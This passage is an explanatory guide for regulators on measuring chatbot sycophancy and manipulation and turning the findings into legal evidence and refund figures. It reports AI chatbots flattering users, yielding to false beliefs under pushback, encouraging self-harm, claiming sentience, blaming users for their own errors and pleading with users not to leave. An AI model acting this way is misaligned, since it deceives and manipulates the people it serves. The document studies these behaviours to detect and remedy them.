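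The 48% is not the share of ordinary conversations that contain a dark pattern, because the test prompts invite dark patterns. The retention prompts come from lonely people asking for a friend, and the sycophancy prompts promote conspiracy theories. The models are also old by now, and the researchers could not test the private instructions that companies add to their consumer products. An agency could still use the method to compare two versions of a chatbot on identical prompts.

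DarkBench tests a model on a single reply, but sycophancy often takes longer to appear. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a mistaken user who keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. One such user believed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Across 100 false beliefs, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to give the correct answer in its first reply in 2% of conversations. Including those cases, it had failed or given in by turn 5 in 25% of conversations and by turn 25 in 65%. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 74% by turn 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97%. On questions that assumed a stereotype, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the stereotype in none of the conversations by turn 5, but in 20% by turn 25.

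A company may reply that its model got the facts wrong. For models whose written reasoning they could read, Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which the model gave in. The correct answer was still present in 50% to 89% of those replies, which suggests sycophancy rather than ignorance.

Few real users argue a single point for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of five user messages and five replies, in which the simulated user repeats a request, cites her own experience or gently pushes back. Eight recent models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. Only 6% of the failures that the AI judge cited came in the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed nearly all of them. The failure rates are high partly because the researchers built two versions of each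 scenario and, when only one version made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (one of the eight models) fail, kept that one.

Instructions that users never see can also greatly change how a chatbot behaves. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. It also became colder. Its failure rate in scenarios that tested whether it acknowledged what users had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. An agency needs the instructions that were in force when consumers used the product, or its tests may not reflect how the chatbot behaved with them.

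Researchers usually test models through an API, the programming interface that developers use, because it is quicker than typing into a website. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same accounts of personal quarrels to four chatbots through the API and on the consumer website. They measured how often the replies took the user's side, softened deserved criticism or accepted a self-serving version of events. The rate was higher on the website than through the API for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%), but lower for DeepSeek (60.5% against 68.3%).

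No standard adjustment can convert API results into results for the consumer app, because the API produces higher rates than the app for some models and kinds of behaviour and lower rates for others. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Research assistants tested the chat interface by pasting in every message by hand, and an agency preparing for trial should be willing to do the same.

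The date of a test also matters. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Gemini for sycophancy on a scale of 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the generation between them, 2.5, was markedly more sycophantic. An agency investigating generation 2.5 would have learned little from testing its successor. Investigators should run and save their tests as soon as they open an inquiry, and demand that the company preserve each old version along with its instructions.

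### Donated chats and complaints

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of donated chats. It examines the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some came through a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One user came to believe he had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared him to Einstein. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

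An AI classifier searched the messages for 28 behaviours. It found that 15.5% of users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking and that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, although that correlation doesn't show that the romance kept people talking.

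A defendant's expert could easily attack these figures. Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. They also give two figures, 33% and 17%, for the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts. Their definition of sycophancy includes messages that merely restate what the user has said. These made up 36.3% of the chatbot's output, and a court would be unlikely to accept that such messages are deceptive.

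Even perfect counts from these logs could not show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and then dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. Donation skews the sample even without such a filter. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 of its ten million users, which is 1,000 people. If a tenth of them donate their chats, and only one in 100,000 of the other users does, the agency receives about 100 logs from each group. About half of the donated logs then show serious harm, although only 0.01% of users were seriously harmed.

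Public complaints are also a poor measure of how often a chatbot misbehaves. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, searched a Reddit forum for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimated that 2.56% of the discussion was about delusion and 1.4% about addiction, but warned that such word counts do not measure true prevalence. Complaints are more useful for showing investigators what to look for. Several users said that ChatGPT blamed them for its own mistakes by telling them they had misunderstood, which an agency looking only for flattery would miss.

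### Sampling the company's logs

The agency needs the company's own records to get a figure that covers all users. A court may order the company to provide them, as happened in 2025 when a federal magistrate judge told OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Companies also classify conversations themselves on a large scale, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

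Before counting, the agency has to write a codebook, a set of rules for deciding whether a message contains the behaviour. Different rules can reverse the result. Klem and Peters note that one earlier benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while another ranked it the least. The codebook should therefore define the behaviour to match the agency's legal theory. In the opening example, one code might cover replies that support stopping a prescribed treatment without suggesting that the user see a doctor, and another might cover pleas to stay after a user says she wants to cancel. For manipulation more generally, an agency could start from the 17 tactics used in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which include flattery and false scarcity.

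The codebook also has to separate sycophancy from kindness. "It's tiring to take tablets every day" is kind because it acknowledges how the subscriber feels, while "You know your own body best" is sycophantic because it endorses her decision. For harder cases, Pulipaka and colleagues suggest deleting the sentence that favours the user and checking whether the advice changes. The failure is mild if the advice stays the same and more serious if it changes.

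Moore and colleagues started with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds of trial labelling. They gave each code a description, examples that fit and examples that did not, and for many codes they excluded fiction and role play. An agency could develop its own codes this way on a small batch of conversations. It should then stop changing the rules and apply them to conversations it has not yet read, so that the company cannot say the agency adjusted the definitions to get a high count.

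Sampling messages at random would give too much weight to heavy users. In the delusional-spirals study, one participant supplied 31% of all the messages. To estimate how many people the company exposed, the agency should sample users first and then read each person's chats from a set period. It should sample separately for each model version and each important group, such as teenagers and paying subscribers, because an overall average can hide high rates of misbehavior in a particular month or among a minority of users.

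The agency needs to sample small groups more heavily, then weight the results to correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. If the behaviour reached 8% of teenagers and 2% of adults, and one user in 20 is a teenager, the overall rate is 2.3%. If half the sample were teenagers and the agency forgot to weight the results, it would report 5%.

Detecting rare behaviour requires large samples. If one user in 1,000 had a dangerous exchange, a random sample of 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of containing no such exchange. The agency would also need to know what is missing from the logs, including chats that users deleted. Removing personal details protects privacy, but the company should keep each user's age band, account type and model version in the record. Moore and colleagues, for example, could not tell which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

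People then label part of the sample, ideally without knowing which version produced each conversation. Their labels set the standard for the classifier, so it matters how often they disagree. In the delusional-spirals study, three researchers read each of 560 messages, and all three agreed on 74% of them. They agreed much more on some codes than on others. An agency would do well to build its case only on behaviours that ordinary readers can recognise consistently.

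### Correcting the classifier's errors

No agency can read millions of conversations, so an AI classifier has to label the ones people don't read. Its false alarms and missed cases don't cancel out. Suppose the agency samples 10,000 subscribers of the companion app, and the classifier flags 500 of them (5%) as people whom the chatbot encouraged to stop a medical treatment. Comparison with human labels shows that the classifier catches 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of the other subscribers unflagged (its specificity).

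| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged stopping treatment | 208 | 52 | 260 |
| It did not | 292 | 9,448 | 9,740 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms. Only 3% of unaffected subscribers are wrongly flagged, but there are so many of them that this produces 292 false flags, against 208 correct ones. The number of subscribers actually affected is 260, or 2.6%.

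The agency doesn't know the true figure in advance and has to work back to it. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share is the sum of two parts: real cases that the classifier caught, and false alarms among everyone else. In symbols, flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Solving for prevalence gives:

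**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI classifiers. In the example, it gives (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. For a company with two million subscribers, that is about 52,000 people, compared with 100,000 using the uncorrected 5% flag rate.

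The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the classifier correctly passes 95% of unaffected subscribers instead of 97%, the top of the fraction becomes 0.05 + 0.95 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is zero and false alarms alone would explain every flag. At 94% the estimate is negative, which means the agency has misjudged the error rates or drawn an unlucky sample. Sensitivity matters much less when the behaviour is rare. With specificity at 97%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

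Most of the human labelling should therefore go into measuring specificity. If people label 500 subscribers as unaffected and the classifier agrees on 97% of them, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 95.1% to 98.2%. The corrected prevalence then ranges from 0.1% to 4.1%, or from fewer than 3,000 subscribers to more than 80,000. With 5,000 labels, the range narrows to 2.0% to 3.2%. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in sensitivity and in the sample itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because the denominator is then close to zero.

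The difference was large for the classifier in the delusional-spirals study. On 280 randomly drawn checks across all 28 codes, it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 88%. It flagged 49 messages, while the human majority found the behaviour in 25, and only 19 of its flags (39%) were right.

Individual codes could be less reliable. The study reports that the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages. Human reviewers checked 13 of the messages flagged for this, and a majority agreed with the flag on only 4. If the same proportion held throughout, the true share would be about 12%. Thirteen messages are far too few to establish the lower figure, but this much disagreement makes the 37.5% unsafe to use in court.

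People should read every message that the classifier flags for the most serious behaviours. The classifier marked 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages it marked as violent. Reading flagged messages removes false alarms but does not find cases the classifier missed, so the agency should also check a random sample of unflagged messages.

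An agency needs a separate set of human labels for each chatbot version it intends to compare, because the classifier's error rates may differ between versions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. The classifier had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments, and the researchers had to assume that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs. That assumption is risky for chatbots. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash judged GPT-5 Mini's answers more accurately than its own. If a classifier misses a larger share of the flattery in one version of a chatbot, that version will look better than it is.

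The AI reviewers study also calculated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related. With chat logs, the agency should resample whole users, because a thousand messages from one person provide much less information about the public than one message from each of a thousand people.

A company may respond that its own safety system almost never finds a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) explains why that proves little. In the customer-service-style transaction agents it examined, the AI judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one deployment it flagged nothing. If a company's classifier catches one case in five and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.5%, or 10,000 people among two million subscribers. If the classifier reports zero, the true rate can't be calculated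 this way, and the agency has to label conversations itself.

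## Showing what the behaviour caused

Even after these corrections, a count measures only how often the chatbot misbehaved. The estimate of 52,000 subscribers whom the companion chatbot encouraged to stop a treatment includes some who ignored it and some who had already stopped. To establish harm, an agency has to estimate the behaviour's effect, which is the average outcome among exposed users minus the average outcome the same users would have had in the but-for world.

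Suppose 20% of the 52,000, or 10,400 people, stopped their treatment. If 15% would have stopped whatever the chatbot replied, the chatbot's effect is 5 percentage points, or 2,600 people. Nobody can observe the 15% directly, because all of these users got the encouragement, so the agency has to estimate it from comparable people who did not.

Comparing subscribers the chatbot agreed with to those it told to see a doctor would overstate the chatbot's effect. A sycophantic model follows the user's lead, so it is more likely to agree with people who have already made up their minds, and those people would stop more often in any case. Counting what people did soon after a message has a similar flaw. For example, the FTC's count of subscriptions bought within 24 hours of a misleading message from the dating company Match includes people who would have subscribed anyway.

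Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the frequency of bad messages can also be a poor guide to their effect. They asked 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to make a decision about public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In half of these chats, they also told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

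In the policy chats, an AI judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions changed people's behaviour about equally. When researchers invited participants to give up part of a bonus for a campaign on the issue, 14.7% of those who had talked to the manipulative version agreed, compared with 14.6% for the other version and 12.1% for the cards.

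The kind of cue seemed to matter more. People were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. Still, an agency that just counted cues might rank a chatbot that uses many ineffective ones as more harmful than one that uses a few effective ones.

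### Which comparisons deserve the most weight

The best evidence comes from comparing real users of the defendant's product when chance alone determined who encountered the practice. Other methods lack one or more of these features.

| Method, strongest first | Stand-in for the but-for world | What the agency needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own randomised tests and holdout groups | Users whom the company randomly gave a different version | Lists of who got which version and when, with each user's later activity and payments | The company chose what to test and for how long |
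| Staggered launches, rollbacks and other accidents of timing | Users who got the change earlier or later | Release logs by user and hour, with activity before and after | Other things may change at the same time |
| New randomised experiments | Participants whom researchers randomly gave a different version | The original messages, model version and instructions, and willing participants | People may behave differently in a study |
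| Surveys of how people understood a claim | Respondents who saw the same page without the claim | The original screens and a sample of likely customers | People may not do what they say |

This ranking applies when each method is carried out well. A large, careful experiment is better evidence than a rollback in which five things changed at once. The methods also suit different questions. A company may have tested two versions of its chatbot on millions of people without testing what would happen if it told them about the flattery. Only a new experiment or a survey can then answer that question.

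### The company's own tests

Technology companies routinely run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a test as one of the last steps before an update to ChatGPT. The company gives the new model to a small number of users and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. A company may therefore already have the comparison an agency needs before anyone complains.

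Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, its A/B tests seemed to show that users liked the new model. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals. OpenAI later concluded that the tests had lacked the right measures to detect the problem. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

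People can enjoy flattery and be worse off for it, so such ratings don't prove that customers benefited, although a defendant would offer them as proof. The agency should keep the random groups but measure a different outcome. It could ask the company how often each group came back over the next three months, how many people in each cancelled, and how often the chatbot endorsed their mistakes. The company can answer these questions long after the test ended if it kept the lists of who got which version.

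Some tests are too short to detect slow effects. A person who grows attached to a chatbot over half a year will look normal in a two-week trial. A holdout group is better for this, because the company withholds a feature from a small random share of users for months or years, as Facebook has done with advertisements. If OpenAI kept a holdout group for ChatGPT's memory feature, comparing it with other users would show how much longer people chat because the feature is on.

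The agency should compare everyone assigned to one version of the chatbot with everyone assigned to the other, including people who barely used the chatbot. If flattery drove sceptical users away in the first week, for example, comparing only the users who remained would make the flattering version look more popular than it was, because only the other version's group would still include sceptics.

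Small tests can miss effects that matter. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month when the chatbot accepts the cancellation politely, and 4.5% cancel when it pleads with them, the plea keeps one subscriber in 200 from leaving that month. Among two million subscribers, that is 10,000 people. A test would need about 29,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agency should not accept "no significant difference" from a test of 2,000 people as evidence that the plea was harmless.

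### The GPT-4o rollback

Where no test exists, an agency can look for a date when the product changed. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions, or system prompt, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

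The simplest comparison is between what users did during those few days and what they did before and after. A better one is between free and paying users during the rollback, because OpenAI did not restore the old model for everybody at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on April 29 that free users had their old model back and that paying users would get it later that day. For some hours, free users had the earlier GPT-4o while many paying users still had the flattering one.

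Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose free users sent an average of 10 messages a day before their rollback and 9 after it, while paying users, who still had the update, went from 20 to 19.6 over the same period. Free users' messages fell by 1 a day and paying users' by 0.4. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the rollback reduced free users' messages by 0.6 a day, and the flattery had raised them by about that much.

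OpenAI's lawyers would have several good objections:

- The update also changed how the model used memory, newer data and feedback from users. A rollback removed all of it, so the comparison measures the whole update and not only the flattery.
- The new system prompt had already weakened the flattery by Monday. A comparison of Monday with Tuesday would find too small an effect.
- Much of the exposure fell on a weekend, when people use ChatGPT differently. The agency would need the same days from earlier weeks.
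- Complaints about the model spread quickly. Some people presumably opened ChatGPT just to see how bad it was, and others read its praise more sceptically than they would have a week earlier.
- Free and paying users differ, and the gap between their rollbacks lasted hours. Adding 0.6 messages a day for a few hours says nothing about subscriptions billed monthly.

The release may be more useful than the rollback for showing what the update caused. Nobody had complained yet, and if OpenAI chose at random which users got the update on Thursday and which on Friday, the two groups are comparable. An agency would want the release records even though they cover only about a day.

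The earlier version is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Comparing the two versions therefore shows the effect of the flattery the update added, but not of any that was already there. Some harm also continues after the rollback. A user who quit his job because the chatbot urged him to does not get it back when the old model returns, so activity after the rollback may include damage from before it.

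### Replaced payment cards

In subscription cases, the date a bank card expires is another accident of timing. A subscription normally continues if the subscriber does nothing, but when her card expires, it usually lapses unless she gives the company new card details. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this difference to find out how many people were paying for something they no longer wanted.

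Researchers obtained records from a large American card network for ten subscription services, which they were not allowed to name. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions on cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by 8 points a month for two months around the replacement.

Einav and colleagues looked at other spending on the same accounts to check whether subscribers had moved the payment to a different card. Spending on groceries and petrol, which people do not buy by subscription, returned almost exactly to its old level after the card was replaced. That makes it less likely that people had stopped using the card, although the researchers could not see what one person did across several accounts.

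The researchers then modelled how long people would have subscribed if nothing had stopped them from cancelling. If inattention stopped them, it raised the companies' revenue by an average of 87%, ranging from 14% at one service to more than 200% at another. If the trouble of cancelling stopped them, the average increase was 120%. The data fit both explanations, although the researchers think inattention is probably more important. This is a serious gap in the evidence for an agency, because a company that makes cancelling hard may be breaking the law, while one whose customers forget about a lawful subscription generally is not.

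The study's but-for world is also more favourable to subscribers than the one a court would use. Einav and colleagues compared real subscribers with hypothetical ones who reconsider every month without effort, or whose subscriptions end each month unless they act. A court would ask what people would have done with clear terms and a working cancel button, and many would still have forgotten to cancel. The researchers assumed that people who cancel never return, although about a fifth of accounts that stopped for two months or more restarted during the study period. They also kept the original set of customers fixed, although some people might not have signed up had they foreseen their own inertia.

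An agency can get closer to the legal question by using the method on the defendant's own billing records. Suppose the companion app moved its cancellation link four menus down in January. If retention fell by 6 points at card expiry before the change and by 14 points after it, the extra 8 points suggest that the new menus kept people subscribed who wanted to leave. Among subscribers who tried to cancel, the agency could also compare those who got a plea to stay with those who did not. Because the ten services in the study differed so much, the agency should not apply their average to a company that nobody has studied.

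### Experiments on sign-ups

When the company has no useful records or won't share them, researchers can create the comparison themselves. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered people a data protection and identity theft plan. Some saw a neutral offer, and others saw one with mild or aggressive dark patterns. Participants learned about the deception only at the end, so they had reason to treat the offer as real.

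In slides for California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz (2022) reported that, among people who finished the study, 11% accepted the neutral offer, 26% accepted under the mild design and 42% under the aggressive one. The aggressive design also made some people abandon the study, roughly one in eight by these figures. When Strahilevitz counted quitting as refusing, the rates became 11%, 25% and 37%. The adjusted figures are the ones to use in court, because a customer who closes the page has not bought anything.

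An agency can use these rates to estimate what share of sales a design caused. Under the aggressive design, 37 people in 100 signed up, and about 11 would have done so anyway, so the design caused about 26 of the 37 sign-ups, or 70%. For the mild design, the share is 14 out of 25, or 56%. An agency can't tell from the experiment which 26 people those were, and the experiment ended before anyone saw a bill. Some would presumably have cancelled after the first charge, which would reduce the loss.

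### Experiments on saying goodbye

A companion chatbot can also try to keep people from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with each of six companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to the goodbye manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

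To measure the effect, the researchers built their own companion chatbot on GPT-4 and recruited 1,161 adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. One was a polite farewell, and the other five used tactics from the real apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the five tactics or a slightly different neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

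| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

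De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, which amounts to about three and a half extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. The multiple is so large because people who got a polite farewell sent almost nothing. An agency should also report the difference in seconds, because the company's expert will do so if the agency doesn't.

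The hint of something left to say made people curious, and several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer. Enjoyment does not seem to explain the increase. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave. One person told the chatbot, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST." This is useful evidence of manipulation because people stayed without wanting to. The evidence about why people stayed is weaker than the evidence about how long they stayed, because the researchers randomised the replies but only asked people about their feelings afterwards.

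An agency can also use these results to estimate a total effect, by multiplying the number of manipulative replies by their average effect. In two sets of conversations with companions built on recent language models, about 12% contained a goodbye. If an app has 10 million conversations a month, 12% include a goodbye, and 37% of those get a manipulative reply, the app sends 444,000 manipulative replies a month. The average effect in the experiment, weighted by how often the real apps used each tactic, is about 40 seconds, so the total is roughly 4,900 hours a month. An agency could use this figure to decide whether to investigate, but because the inputs come from different products, it would have to replace all of them with the defendant's own numbers before trial.

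The experiment did not test whether people cancel a subscription, which is the decision that costs the subscriber in the opening example the most. Its participants were only trying to end a chat. A sentence that delays someone for a minute may not affect whether she keeps paying $20 a month. It might also have a larger effect on someone who has talked to the chatbot every evening for half a year than on a stranger. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure purchases, and purchases can't be inferred from how many seconds people stayed in a chat.

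### Experiments on flattery

An experimenter measuring the effect of sycophantic advice has to decide what the honest chatbot would have said. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows how much depends on that choice. In a live experiment, participants described a personal conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The paper reports that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more inclined to rely on the AI.

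The comparison chatbot was told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," while staying polite and empathetic, so it was not neutral. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery. If flattery makes people 5 points less willing to apologise than a balanced answer would, and criticism makes them 10 points more willing, the experiment will find a 15-point gap, but only 5 points of it will be harm caused by flattery.

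The design is reasonable for showing that a chatbot's attitude can change how people handle a quarrel. For enforcement, it needs a third group that talks to a chatbot without the trait, such as an earlier version of the same model or the same version instructed to be accurate. Quarrels are also hard to judge because the chatbot gets only one side of the story, and some users are in the right. An agency would have stronger evidence if it used questions with known answers and counted how many people left the conversation believing something false.

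The DeepMind study has a related problem. Its control group read cards that argued for one side, so the study compares a persuasive conversation with persuasive text. It probably understates the effect of one-sided persuasion relative to balanced information. It can separate manipulation from ordinary argument only by comparing the two versions of the chatbot. In the policy chats, that comparison showed no significant difference on any of the four measures of belief and behaviour.

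### Surveys of what people understood

Surveys are most useful for measuring the beliefs a claim creates. The agency could show half of a sample the companion app's original sign-up page and the other half the same page without the words "honest advice, even when it's hard to hear." It would then ask everyone an open question about what the chatbot does, followed by specific ones. If 60% of those who saw the promise expect the chatbot to contradict them when they are wrong, and 25% of the others expect the same, the promise created that belief in 35% of people. Without the second group, the agency would also count people who would expect this of any chatbot.

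To estimate lost sales, the survey could tell another group about the sycophancy and ask who would still subscribe. Surveys are weaker here because they tend to exaggerate the effect of disclosure. People find it easy to say they would refuse a product when the choice is hypothetical, and an explanation on a survey screen gets more attention than a notice on a real sign-up page.

The goodbye experiments show that what people say they will do can differ from what they do. People who only read the reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm rated themselves likely to quit the app. People who got that reply in a real chat stayed four times as long as those who got a polite farewell. The same person could stay to complain today and delete the app next week. But an agency that had only the survey would conclude that the tactic drives customers away. It would also overlook the most effective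 tactic, hinting that the chatbot has more to say, because readers were no more inclined to quit over it than over a neutral reply.

### From the laboratory to a named product

An agency with a strong experiment on a chatbot that researchers built may want to use it against a defendant whose product is similar. The agency can argue that random assignment makes the experiment reliable about cause and effect, and that the researchers copied their messages from real apps. De Freitas and colleagues also repeated the test of the most effective reply on 1,160 people, in a sample chosen to represent the US population, and got a similar result. The result was the same whether people had talked to the chatbot for 5 minutes or 15, so the tactic does not seem to depend on a long relationship. The agency can argue that if paid participants stay longer in response to the tactic, lonely subscribers may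 well do the same. If the company refuses to release its own tests, the agency can add that this weakens any objection to relying on tests by outsiders.

The company can answer that its customers chose the product, know it well and may have learned to ignore its pleas. A pop-up message told participants in the goodbye experiment when to say farewell, and they had set aside time for a paid study, whereas real users often say goodbye because they have something else to do. The company's app may also run on a different model with different instructions, and chatbots can behave quite differently on a website and through an API.

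The DeepMind results favour the company here, because the same model's effects varied widely by subject. Among people who began on the other side of the investment question, 65% switched after talking to the version told to manipulate, 62% after talking to the version without those orders, and 35% after reading the cards. In the health task, the corresponding figures were 55%, 41% and 46%. The version without those orders was also significantly worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it less persuasive, or the health cards may have been unusually persuasive. In either case, an agency could not apply the investment result to advice about blood-pressure tablets.

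Results also varied by country, with those from India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Differences within a country could also change the total. Luguri and Strahilevitz found less educated people significantly more susceptible to dark patterns, although other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to notice them. If a design raises sign-ups by 30 points among people without a degree and by 15 points among graduates, the average effect in a study split equally between the two is 22.5 points. For a product with 80% graduates among its users, it would be 18. An agency that knows who uses the product can correct for this if the study was large enough to measure each group separately.

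How much these objections matter depends on what the agency has to prove. A laboratory experiment showing that a very similar message influences people is good evidence that the practice is likely to influence them too. That is often enough to support a finding that the practice is material or likely to cause injury. But the experiment is poor evidence for a precise number of lost hours or unwanted purchases, because the total multiplies any error in the measured effect by the number of users.

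The agency can check a laboratory result against the defendant's logs. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same goodbye may get a plea to stay in one conversation and a plain farewell in another. Investigators could have the company regenerate the reply to each logged goodbye perhaps 50 times, with the same preceding conversation, to estimate how likely a plea was. They would then compare users who were equally likely to get a plea but got different replies. If those who got a plea stayed about 40 seconds longer, the laboratory figure holds for this product. If they also cancelled less often over the following month, the agency has evidence of an effect on cancellations, which the laboratory study did not measure.

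This check works only if the company kept the old model, its instructions and whatever the chatbot remembered about each user. Otherwise the reruns would estimate the wrong likelihoods, and the agency could again mistake a difference between users for an effect of the reply. The check also works better for single replies than for patterns of behaviour that build up over months. If a chatbot flatters the same person every evening, there may be no comparable user who got honest answers, in which case the agency would need a holdout group or a long experiment.

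## Turning lost money into a refund figure

An agency can measure subscription fees better than any other part of the injury, because the company recorded every payment. The agency still has to decide which payments to count. In deception cases, federal courts let it start with everything customers paid and leave the defendant to argue for a lower figure. In other cases, the agency has to estimate how many customers the practice affected, and judges have been less willing to accept those estimates.

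### Net revenue and the burden of proof

*Federal Trade Commission v. Commerce Planet, Inc* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the steps for calculating a refund. Commerce Planet offered a free kit on selling through eBay and asked for a card number to cover postage. Under the fine print, anyone who ordered the kit also joined a web-hosting service, which cost $29.95 to $59.95 a month unless they cancelled within 14 days. Many customers found out from their card bills.

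The FTC first had to show that its figure, $36.4 million in net revenue, reasonably approximated the company's unjust gains. The company could not subtract its running costs because the measure is revenue, not profit. The FTC had proved that the misleading offer was material and widespread, so the court presumed that everyone who paid had relied on it. Charles Gugliuzza, the company's former president, then had to prove that the figure was too high, and any remaining uncertainty counted against him.

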